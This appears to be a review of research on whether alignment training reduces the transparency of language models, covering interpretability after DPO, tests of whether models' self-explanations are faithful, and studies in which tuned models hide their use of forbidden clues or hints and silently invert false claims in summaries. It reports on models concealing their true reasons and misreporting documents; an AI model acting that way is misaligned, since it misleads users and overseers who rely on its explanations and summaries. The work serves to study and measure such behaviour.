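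The most direct evidence about readability came from translating the most prominent MLP dimensions into words. In a model trained on the toxicity data, the results for the last layer included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", while those for the early layers were mostly meaningless fragments. This compares layers within a trained model, so it does not show that training made any of them clearer. Later work on other internal effects of alignment training gives little support to the idea that DPO generally makes networks more readable.

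### What alignment training changes

One way to find out where training acted is to move activations from one model to another. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, using 80 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the base model favoured the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$:

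$$\Delta = \log p(y_w) - \log p(y_l)$$

Chaudhury then replaced the base model's activations with the Instruct model's, one layer at a time, and measured $\Delta$ again. $\Delta$ rose most when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network. As a control, Chaudhury also swapped in random activations.

Chaudhury also used a regression to test at which layers the distance between the two models' activations predicted the size of the effect. The method, LASSO, sets the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero. Of the 16 layers, only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. The negative sign means that a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller effect, which is not what one would expect if that layer held the alignment.

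In another test, Chaudhury reduced the Instruct model's layer 9 activations to their four main components before the swap. The effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised and *low-rank*, meaning it involves only a few directions. But these components came from the Instruct model's full activations, not from the difference between the two models, so they may include a lot that the base model already had. Chaudhury also describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

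Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, studied DPO itself and went further, describing it as a shift along nearly one direction. They start from the way a language model picks its next word. If $h$ is the final internal state and $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the vectors for a preferred and a rejected word, then

$$\log p(w) - \log p(l) = h \cdot (e_w - e_l)$$

and DPO can widen the gap by pushing $h$ along $e_w - e_l$. The algebra does not show that every prompt is pushed the same way, since each pair of words has its own difference vector and an answer contains many words. That has to come from measurement.

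Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and recorded how the final state changed for each prompt in a new set. They averaged these changes to get one vector, $v$, and compared it with the change for each prompt. The cosines clustered between 0.92 and 0.96. Squaring them gives the share of each change that lies along $v$, about 85% to 92%. DPO therefore moved the final states in much the same direction, but 8% to 15% of each change was specific to the prompt or lay in another direction.

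The direction also affected behaviour. Adding a moderate amount of $v$ to the base model's state improved its alignment scores, but adding more made its answers drift away from the question. Subtracting $v$ from the trained model made it behave almost like the base model again. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe, but the experiment can't establish that. The model's output is computed from the final state, so any change in behaviour has to appear there, wherever in the network it began.

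Raina and colleagues place the shift mainly in layers 22 to 30, near the end of the network, while Chaudhury places alignment in the middle. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different models and different training. They also used different criteria. Chaudhury looked for the layer where a swap had the most effect, while Raina and colleagues looked for the layers where the change was closest to a single direction. But the results do not yet establish where in a network alignment is localised.

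### A comparison of six algorithms

Sinha and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training models from three families (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B) with six algorithms. Four of the algorithms were DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO. The other two were SimPO, a variant of DPO without the reference copy, and GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

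They measured readability with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to recover information from a model's activations. They subtracted the activations at the end of a rejected answer from those at the end of the preferred one, and trained the probe to tell this difference from its reverse. If the probe does well, the model's activations separate good answers from bad in a simple way. The table shows the overall results for Llama and Qwen alongside their scores on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality scored out of ten by a language model.

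| Algorithm | Probe, compared with the starting model | Llama score | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | Better | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Better | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | About the same | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| DPO | Worse | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | Worse | 2.12 | 5.41 |

KTO and DPO left answer quality almost unchanged but moved the probe's performance in opposite directions. This suggests that preference optimisation does not always hide what a model has learned about good answers. The crosscoder results suggest how DPO and ORPO may have hidden it. The trained models still shared most features with the starting models, but DPO had rotated many of the shared features, and ORPO had weakened many of them.

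The comparison does not show how alignment trades off against transparency, because MT-Bench covers tasks such as mathematics, coding and role-play rather than human values. If DPO made the models more aligned than KTO did, that could still explain its worse probe results. The algorithms also used different versions of the training dataset. The starting models were already tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment measures the effect of further preference training rather than alignment from scratch.

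The SAE part of the study is harder to trust. Sinha and colleagues followed one feature per model and found that ORPO sharply reduced its activation in Llama and Qwen. They report that each SAE has 4,096 features, but the three features they followed are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, so their description of the SAEs must be wrong somewhere. The probe results do not depend on the SAEs.

DPO raised decorrelation in the experiments of Yan and colleagues but made preferences harder to read in those of Sinha and colleagues. These results are compatible, because a network can produce more varied activations across inputs while the difference between a good and a bad answer becomes harder for a simple classifier to find. Sinha and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DPO made toxicity harder to read in a model's early layers and moved the information to later ones, and other work in which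 RLVR weakened probes even as behaviour seemed to improve. A probe that worked before a stage of training may therefore need to be tested again afterwards, and possibly rebuilt at another layer.

### Understanding the change without understanding the model

A small change is easier to study than a whole model. If DPO adds something close to one vector, a researcher can examine a few thousand numbers instead of seven billion parameters, and can add or remove the vector to see how the answers change. Much of what people already knew about the base model should also still apply. Researchers can also anticipate what the change will contain. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use SAE features to identify which concepts separate preferred from rejected answers before training on those answers.

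The rest of the model is a different matter. Raina and colleagues summarise the effect of DPO on a prompt $x$ as

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_{\text{base}}(x) + \alpha(x)\,v$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is how far the prompt's state moves. Suppose that $v$ makes a refusal more likely. If $\alpha(x)$ is much larger for dangerous requests, then something in the network must recognise them, and $v$ does not show what. If $\alpha(x)$ is about the same for every prompt, then the model refuses some requests and answers others because $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ already differed between them. Either way, the explanation runs through billions of parameters that the base model learned from text.

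In the vaccine summary, too, a direction that makes harmless summaries more likely might explain the words "no link", but the model also had to recognise that the document's claim was false, and it probably learned to do that long before alignment training. So if the low-rank accounts are right, they are evidence that DPO adds little opacity, but the base model was already opaque, so they don't show that the aligned model is transparent.

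For many purposes, a partial understanding of a model is enough. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted effort from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work towards questions with more immediate uses in safety, such as what caused a particular unwanted behaviour.

### Neurons may be cleaner than they looked

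Several findings from 2026 challenge the pessimism about reading whole models, which rests largely on superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. If so, researchers may not always need to train a second network to trace a computation.

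Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader argument in October. The early evidence for superposition came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. With later architectural improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn. In this case, a change meant to make networks more capable also made them easier to interpret, the opposite of what the capability claim predicts.

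For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one function each. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the team kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer on each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

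That test used one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for its error to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore cleaner by proportion, but someone tracing a single prediction has many more neurons to look at. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether interpretability gets worse with size.

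The text used for such tests also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the Goodfire work but points out that people want interpretability partly to explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Neuron descriptions that are good on ordinary text might not hold in those situations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, rather than what makes it fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, responds to two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the same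 word, "John", for both. By this standard, a neuron can respond to a wide range of inputs and still be easy to interpret, as long as its output has a consistent meaning.

Neither Cammarata's 90% nor Shone and Dunlap's 1% comes from comparing a base model with an aligned one. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct example comes from a post-trained model, so the method is not limited to base models. But even if most neurons are readable, alignment could have made them slightly more or less readable, or had no effect.

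The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Some models had been fine-tuned to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and others had learned to misbehave broadly after narrow training on bad examples. Fine-tuning mostly gave new uses to functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, and looking at the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. These experiments did not test alignment training, but if it also reuses existing functions, descriptions of a base model's neurons should remain useful after the model has been aligned.

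## Do aligned models explain their answers less faithfully?

Most people can't inspect a model's neurons, but they can ask it why it gave an answer. Researchers test whether this reply, or *self-explanation*, is faithful by changing the input or tracing the input's effects through the network, then checking whether the explanation fits the results.

### Adding a word

The inserted-word test, also called the *counterfactual test*, checks whether a model's explanation mentions an added word that changed its answer, as a faithful explanation should. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 75 models from 13 families.

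One of their questions described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to judge whether the description implied that the man was outdoors. At first it gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. It explained the new answer by saying that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. But the man was sweeping the ground in the original text too, so that cannot be why the answer changed. The explanation didn't mention "greyish", so it counts as unfaithful under the test.

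The check for a mention is crude because it looks only for the inserted word itself. An explanation that called "greyish" irrelevant would pass, and one that used a synonym would fail. So that a model can't score well by copying out the whole question, Siegel and colleagues also count how often explanations mention inserted words that didn't change the answer. Their score is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that mentions everything gets no credit.

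Correlation is also flawed, because it favours short explanations when few insertions matter. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed the Qwen model's answer. Suppose one model's long explanations mention 80% of the words that mattered and 50% of those that didn't, while another model's short explanations mention 35% and 5%. The gap is 30 percentage points for both, but at that 1.4% rate the correlation is about 0.07 for the long explanations and 0.16 for the short ones. Siegel and colleagues therefore also asked tuned models for explanations at several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and combined the results into one score that runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

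### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a measure that needs no inserted words. *CC-SHAP* checks whether the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation. It has four steps:

1. Hide various combinations of input words and see how the probability of the answer changes. Averaging over many combinations gives each word a contribution, called its Shapley value, which can be negative.
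2. Do the same for every word of the explanation.
3. Divide each contribution by the total size of all the contributions, so that the two sets are on the same scale, and average over the words of the explanation.
4. Compute the cosine between the two sets.

If $a_j$ is the share of input word $j$ in the answer and $e_j$ is its share in the explanation, the score is

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

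A score of 1 means that the two patterns match, and −1 means that they are opposite. Here is how it might work for the man with the broom, with invented numbers and two possible explanations:

| Part of the input | Share in the answer | Share in explanation A | Share in explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "greyish" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "sweeping the ground" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
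| **CC-SHAP** | | **0.40** | **0.98** |

Explanation A scores badly because the sweeping influenced its wording far more than it influenced the answer.

Hiding words at random can produce prompts that make little sense, and a model's response to them may reveal little about how it handles normal text. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* therefore proposes *causal faithfulness* (CaF), which uses *activation patching*. The researcher first runs the model normally, then runs it again with a few input words swapped for others that reverse the correct answer. In a third run, the researcher keeps the swapped words but restores the original activation at a single word and layer. If the original answer has a probability of 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 after the swap and 0.6 after the restoration, the restored activation has an effect of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

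Repeating this for every word and layer from the swap onwards gives a grid of effects for the answer. The same procedure gives a grid for the explanation, and CaF is the cosine similarity between the two. It is stricter than CC-SHAP in that the answer and the explanation have to depend on the same layers as well as the same words.

In a test on a small Gemma model, patching gave the swapped words more weight than the rest of the input in nearly 95% of cases. The Shapley method did so in 12% of the cases where the model saw the altered statement. This favours patching, although part of the difference comes from the method itself, because patching measures recovery from a change to those same words.

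Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all existing tests, including their own, measure *self-consistency*, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could use the same input words for its answer and its explanation but process them in different ways. CaF partly addresses this by looking inside the network. But neither CC-SHAP nor CaF takes account of what the explanation claims. If "greyish" influenced a model's answer but the model wrote that it had no effect, the word would strongly influence that sentence too, and the score could be high even though the sentence was false.

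### Base models against tuned ones

On these tests, tuned models' explanations are mostly at least as faithful as those of the base models they came from. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* compared base and tuned Gemma 2 models at three sizes, using 100 questions from each of three tasks. The table gives CaF multiplied by 100, first for the base model and then for the tuned one.

| Task | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
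|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 13 → 25 | 18 → 39 | 34 → 37 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 8 → 11 | 26 → 41 | 34 → 39 |
| Recognising statements that defy common sense | −6 → 44 | 24 → 40 | 39 → 51 |

CaF was higher for the tuned model in all nine pairs, averaging 36 against 21 for the base models. The tuned models were also more accurate in eight of the pairs, so greater capability might explain the difference. Comparing models of different sizes but similar accuracy suggests that capability isn't the full explanation. On commonsense questions, the tuned 2-billion-parameter model and the base 9-billion-parameter model both got 58% right, but CaF was 25 for the tuned model and 18 for the base one. On each of the other two tasks, the tuned and base models closest in accuracy were within one point of each other, and CaF was again higher for the tuned model,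 at 41 against 34 and 44 against 24.

The difference in prompts is still a problem, because only the base models saw worked examples. The results also depend on the metric. On CC-SHAP, the tuned 27-billion-parameter model's score fell sharply on commonsense questions and less on the other two tasks, from 62 to 54 and from 82 to 76. The evidence that tuning helps is therefore weakest for the largest model.

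Parcalabescu and Frank made a similar comparison with older models: two sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. For explanations given after the answer, the tuned version had the higher CC-SHAP score in 13 of 15 comparisons across three tasks. Both exceptions involved the larger Falcon model. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Mistral 7B's score rose from −0.08 to 0.18 with tuning. For reasoning written before the answer, the tuned version scored higher in only 9 of 15 comparisons.

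The highest-scoring tuned model in those comparisons reached only 0.25 for explanations given after the answer, while CC-SHAP scores in the Gemma study went as high as 0.98. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

Siegel and colleagues made the most careful comparison, testing 34 base models and their tuned counterparts and giving worked examples to both. The tuned models explained their answers more faithfully than the base models on commonsense questions, but less faithfully when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

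Length probably explains much of this. Base models copied the length of the human explanations in their prompts, which were longer than the tuned models' explanations for the commonsense questions and shorter for the sentence pairs. The shorter explanations scored better in both cases, as expected from a correlation that penalises unnecessary mentions. When Siegel and colleagues measured necessary and unnecessary mentions separately, base and tuned models of the same size were often at different points on the same trade-off between the two. Asking a tuned model for more or less detail could move it along this trade-off, but tuning did not clearly make the trade-off better or worse.

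Within each model family, larger models gave more faithful explanations, and faithfulness also rose with accuracy. This contradicts the claim that more capable models are less faithful, at least when models explain their own answers to everyday questions.

These comparisons are therefore evidence against a general trade-off, but they do not show that alignment improves explanations. A tuned model has usually gone through both SFT and preference optimisation, and has learned to follow instructions as well as to act on values. Preference optimisation could make explanations less faithful while SFT improves their faithfulness by a larger amount.

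### When admitting the reason costs reward

A reward model, like a human labeller, has no access to how the language model reached its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied what happens when the prompt contains a useful clue but forbids the model to use it. A model that uses the clue anyway appears to have obeyed unless it says so.

The experiments use two settings. In "Math Book", the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a small book of problems with some solutions, including the one for this problem, and tells the model not to use the solutions. In "BiasQA", the model chooses between a male and a female pronoun in a sentence about, say, a toolmaker and a client. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

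To find out whether a model used the clue, Ferreira and colleagues ran each prompt again without it. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the job title with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The original answer was correct (in Math Book) or stereotypical (in BiasQA).
- The answer without the clue was not.
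- The explanation did not admit to using the clue.

The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already broke the rule. It solved 74.8% of the problems with the solutions in the prompt and 56.7% without them, but acknowledged using them in only 1.6% of its responses.

Ferreira and colleagues then tested a public reward model with 27 billion parameters. For each of 200 algebra problems, they had a larger model write a wrong response, a correct response that admitted using the solutions and a correct response that didn't. The reward model scored correct responses higher than wrong ones, but when the prompt contained the rule, it gave lower scores to correct responses that admitted breaking it. When the researchers removed the rule, correct responses scored well with or without the admission. The penalty therefore came from the conflict with the instruction.

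This preference has an effect even without further training. When the researchers sampled 16 responses from the starting model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

For the training experiment, the researchers drew ten responses to each prompt and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as the preference pair for DPO. They repeated this with a second reward model of 8 billion parameters.

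They also tried to fix this. If removing the clue changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response disclosing that the clue had been used, before the reward model scored it. This let the reward model penalise hidden use of the clue as well as open use. One version added the sentence whenever the answer changed, while a stricter version added it only if the answer changed from correct or stereotypical to something else. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, both for the model's single most likely response and for the majority answer among 16 samples.

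| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| – with repair, any change | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| – with repair, strict | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| – with repair, any change | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
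| – with repair, strict | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

Ordinary DPO made explanations less faithful in six of the eight comparisons. The worst case was BiasQA with the 27-billion-parameter reward model, where the majority figure rose from 14.1% to 25.0%. Unfaithfulness on BiasQA did not rise with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the effect depends on which answers the reward model scores highly.

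The repair worked well on BiasQA, where it brought every figure below its pre-DPO level. It was much weaker on Math Book. With the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the strict version recovered only 1.4 of the 6.7 points lost in the majority figure, and the looser version made the figure slightly worse. In a separate check without training, adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from knowing which responses had depended on the clue.

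The repair did little to increase disclosure on Math Book. At most about 5% of single responses disclosed use of the solutions, whichever version of the training the model had received. On BiasQA with the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the repair made single responses somewhat less stereotyped and disclosure somewhat more common. An explanation can stop being unfaithful because the model no longer uses the clue, which improves the model's behaviour but not its reporting.

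Some of the numbers are uncertain. A language model judged whether each explanation disclosed the use of the clue, and its judgments matched human labels 95% of the time on Math Book but only 79% of the time on BiasQA. An answer can also change for reasons other than the missing clue, especially when the sentence doesn't determine which of two pronouns is right. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment measures the effect of further preference optimisation, and it does so only on prompts designed to create a conflict.

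It is also doubtful that the model became more aligned. After DPO with the 27-billion-parameter reward model, its share of stereotypical single responses on BiasQA rose from 60.3% to 65.9%, despite the instruction to avoid stereotypes. By this measure, the model became less aligned as well as less faithful. The repair then improved both, so the model had been short of the Pareto frontier and at least part of the loss was fixable. The experiment shows that preference optimisation can make explanations less faithful, but it doesn't show that better behaviour requires less faithful explanations.

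### How both results can be true

The comparisons of base and tuned models use everyday questions about common sense and the meaning of sentences. Siegel and colleagues point out that when a model answers such questions well, plausibility and faithfulness probably don't conflict. People would solve the problem in much the same way as the model, so an explanation that sounds right to them will often describe the model accurately too. In these cases, preference optimisation can reward plausible explanations without making them less faithful.

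A model might therefore score well without describing its own reasoning at all. Siegel and colleagues found that base models imitating human explanations were about as faithful as tuned models. They suggest that such an explanation may be faithful only because the method people would use happens to be the one that works best. To test this, they propose using questions that can reasonably be answered by several methods. Researchers could change the input so that it affects only some of those methods, then check whether the explanation matches the one the model used.

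Math Book and BiasQA are different because the model's true reason for its answer is one it is not supposed to have. The plausible explanation then differs from the faithful one, and a reward model given only the text will score the plausible one higher.

An average over many questions can hide a drop in faithfulness on the few that involve a conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of questions are ordinary and 5% involve a conflict. Tuning raises the share of faithful explanations from 50% to 70% on the ordinary questions, because the model has learned how to explain itself, but lowers it from 40% to 20% on the conflict questions. Overall faithfulness rises from 49.5% to 67.5%, even though it has halved on the questions where an honest explanation would matter most.

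This account fits the results, but none of these four studies tested it by measuring the same models, before and after alignment training, on both kinds of question. If it is right, tests on everyday questions will overstate how trustworthy models are when their real reason for an answer is a prejudice, a forbidden shortcut or an attempt to deceive.

### Do reasoning models admit using hints?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, which gives them more room to mention what influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) breaks down the same 10,276 cases used to compare marking methods by model and by type of hint. In each case, a hint had led a model to a wrong answer. The 12 models have public weights and range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The acknowledgement rates given here come from Claude Sonnet 4's marking.

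DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint in 89.9% of such cases and Seed-1.6-Flash in 39.7%, with the other ten models in between. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which introduced these kinds of hint, found 39%. Young attributes the difference partly to the later study's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement.

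A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and the reverse in only 0.5%. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. The table combines the two papers' results for the five hints that consisted of added text.

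| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it | Reasoning mentioned it, answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| It is the answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 62.7% |

Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in their reasoning more often than any other hint. This is probably because the prompt told them to use the information, whereas Math Book forbade it, so mentioning the key did not mean admitting that they had disobeyed.

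The final answers mentioned the key much less often. Young suggests that training that rewards only the answer teaches a model to leave out anything that might look bad there but keep it in the reasoning, where it is useful. Neither paper tests this. The difference could also arise because the answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention anything except the choice, and because a long chain of thought has many more chances to contain a keyword such as "source" or "previously" by accident.

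Neither paper isolates the effect of alignment training, because both tested only finished models. *Lie to Me* concludes that training method and model family predict acknowledgement better than size does, and size explained only about 7% of the variation. But the models it lists as trained by reinforcement learning alone include both the best and the worst of the twelve, so that label predicts very little. The label also does not distinguish training on human preferences from RLVR.

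Two of the twelve models are from the OLMo family. The 32-billion-parameter model acknowledged hints in 81.0% of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter model in 56.9%. Researchers could use the published OLMo 3 checkpoints to give the same hints to one model after each stage of training (SFT, DPO and RLVR). That would show whether preference optimisation makes a model less likely to acknowledge a hint that changed its answer.

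## Do aligned models hide the changes they make to what they report?

People who ask for a summary usually don't want to read the whole document, so they are unlikely to notice if the summary changes what the document says. Zahraei and colleagues measured how often summaries make such changes, in the most direct test so far of whether alignment training makes models less transparent.

### The same document with a different claim

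Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The claim in the *confirming* version fits what models have learned (for example, that the Earth orbits the Sun), while the claim in the *opposing* version contradicts it (for example, that the Sun orbits the Earth). The model summarises each document in one sentence.

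The safety group (386 pairs) covers false claims about health and science, and stereotypes about social groups. The capability group (248 pairs) covers harmless factual and mathematical errors. The other 306 pairs cover contested questions in politics, history and science, on which models should have no firm view.

The main measure is the *FaithGap*:

$$\text{FaithGap} = F_{\text{confirming}} - F_{\text{opposing}}$$

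$F$ is the percentage of summaries that are faithful to the document. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 97.1% on confirming documents and 89.9% on opposing ones, a gap of 7.2 points. Only the confirming summary was faithful in 89 of the 940 pairs, and only the opposing one in 21. The difference of 68 pairs accounts for the 7.2-point gap. A model that was simply bad at summarising would do badly on both versions, so its gap would be near zero.

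The two claims in a pair sometimes differ in more than whether they are true. One pair contrasts the statement that race does not determine a person's character with the claim that Black people are harder to work with. The second claim is both false and offensive, and a model might change it for either reason. The contested group is also an imperfect control because it includes the claim that the Armenian genocide is an exaggeration, on which models probably have a firm view.

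The 22 checkpoints include two sizes each of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, taken after each stage of post-training. The others are finished models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Open changes and hidden ones

A language model sorted the summaries into eight types, illustrated here with the vaccine document.

| What the summary does | Example | Counts as faithful |
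|---|---|---|
| Reports the claim | "A large study concluded that the MMR vaccine causes autism." | Yes |
| Adds a separate disclaimer | The same sentence, then "(Note: the scientific evidence contradicts this.)" | Yes |
| Hedges | "A study claims that the vaccine causes autism." | No |
| Labels the claim | "A study falsely concluded that the vaccine causes autism." | No |
| Appends a correction | "A study concluded that the vaccine causes autism. However, it does not." | No |
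| Reframes the document | "This is a fictional study about vaccines." | No |
| Refuses | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silently inverts the claim | "A large study found no link between the vaccine and autism." | No |

On 100 sample outputs, this judge always agreed with the majority of five people about whether a summary was faithful. However, *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdicts when a document contradicts what the judge knows.

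The FaithGap gives the last six types equal weight, but some of them hide nothing. From an appended correction, the reader learns both what the document says and that the model's answer departs from it. A refusal leaves the reader uninformed but not misled. Only silent inversion leaves the reader with a false belief about the document and no sign that anything is wrong. The FaithGap therefore measures how often models depart from a document because of its claim, and the rate of silent inversion is better evidence of concealment.

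### The effect of each training stage

The gap at least doubled at the DPO stage in all four models with published checkpoints.

| FaithGap, in points | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Faithfulness to confirming documents stayed above 95% throughout, so the models could still summarise. RLVR, which rewards correct answers, reduced the gap slightly in two models and left it about the same in the other two.

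Silent inversion also rose after DPO. On opposing safety documents, Tulu 3 70B inverted the claim in 6.2% of summaries after SFT and 46.9% after DPO, while the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The SFT model rarely hedged on these documents, and hedging rose only slightly after DPO, from 2.3% to 4.9%, so DPO mostly replaced faithful summaries with inverted ones. These figures don't support Zahraei and colleagues' view that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible.

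The 46.9% figure also depends on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, which here were just "You are a helpful assistant." Without that sentence, silent inversion after DPO was 27.2%, and the model labelled the claim as false in 17.4% of summaries, up from about 7%. The FaithGap changed much less, from 31.2 to 27.9 points. Removing one sentence from the prompt therefore led the model to disclose many of the changes it had hidden, but made it only slightly more faithful.

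A separate analysis of OLMo 3 7B included the base model. The team sampled 128 summaries of each document from the finished model, then measured how much the document raised each summary's probability at earlier checkpoints:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)}{|y|}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt containing the document, $y$ is the summary and $|y|$ is its length. Faithful summaries scored higher than unfaithful ones more than half the time at every stage. On safety documents, however, this preference fell sharply at DPO and recovered only partly afterwards, so the finished model preferred faithful summaries less strongly than the base model did. On the other two groups, it preferred them more strongly than the base model did.

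The results for DPO also depend on the form of the answer. In one variation, models answered a question about what the study concluded, and in another they said whether the document supported a stated claim, contradicted it, or did neither. On the questions, Tulu 3 8B had a gap of 26.3 points after SFT and 23.2 after DPO. On the three-way choice, the 70B model's gap was 34.1 points after SFT and 37.5 after DPO. In these cases DPO added little or nothing to the existing gap. OLMo 3 32B fits the original account better, since its gap rose from 3.8 to 14.8 points on the questions and from 3.7 to 22.8 on the three-way choice.

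### Larger models

In all five families of open models, the larger finished model had the bigger gap on summaries. Llama 3.1's gap rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, while Gemma 3's rose only from 10.7 at 12 billion to 13.5 at 27 billion. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs and detect conflicts with them more reliably.

Before preference optimisation, the gap did not always grow with model size. After SFT, it was 6.3 points for the smaller Tulu model and 4.2 for the larger one, although it grew with size in OLMo 3. The Tulu results suggest that a larger model may be better at spotting a false claim but changes the claim only after training has rewarded such changes.

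Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap on these summaries, at 32.3 points, but it hid very little. The table shows the percentage of summaries with each outcome for opposing safety documents.

| Model | Faithful | Silently inverted | Changed in another way or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B after SFT | 90.9 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B after DPO | 36.3 | 46.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.7 | 27.5 | 16.8 |
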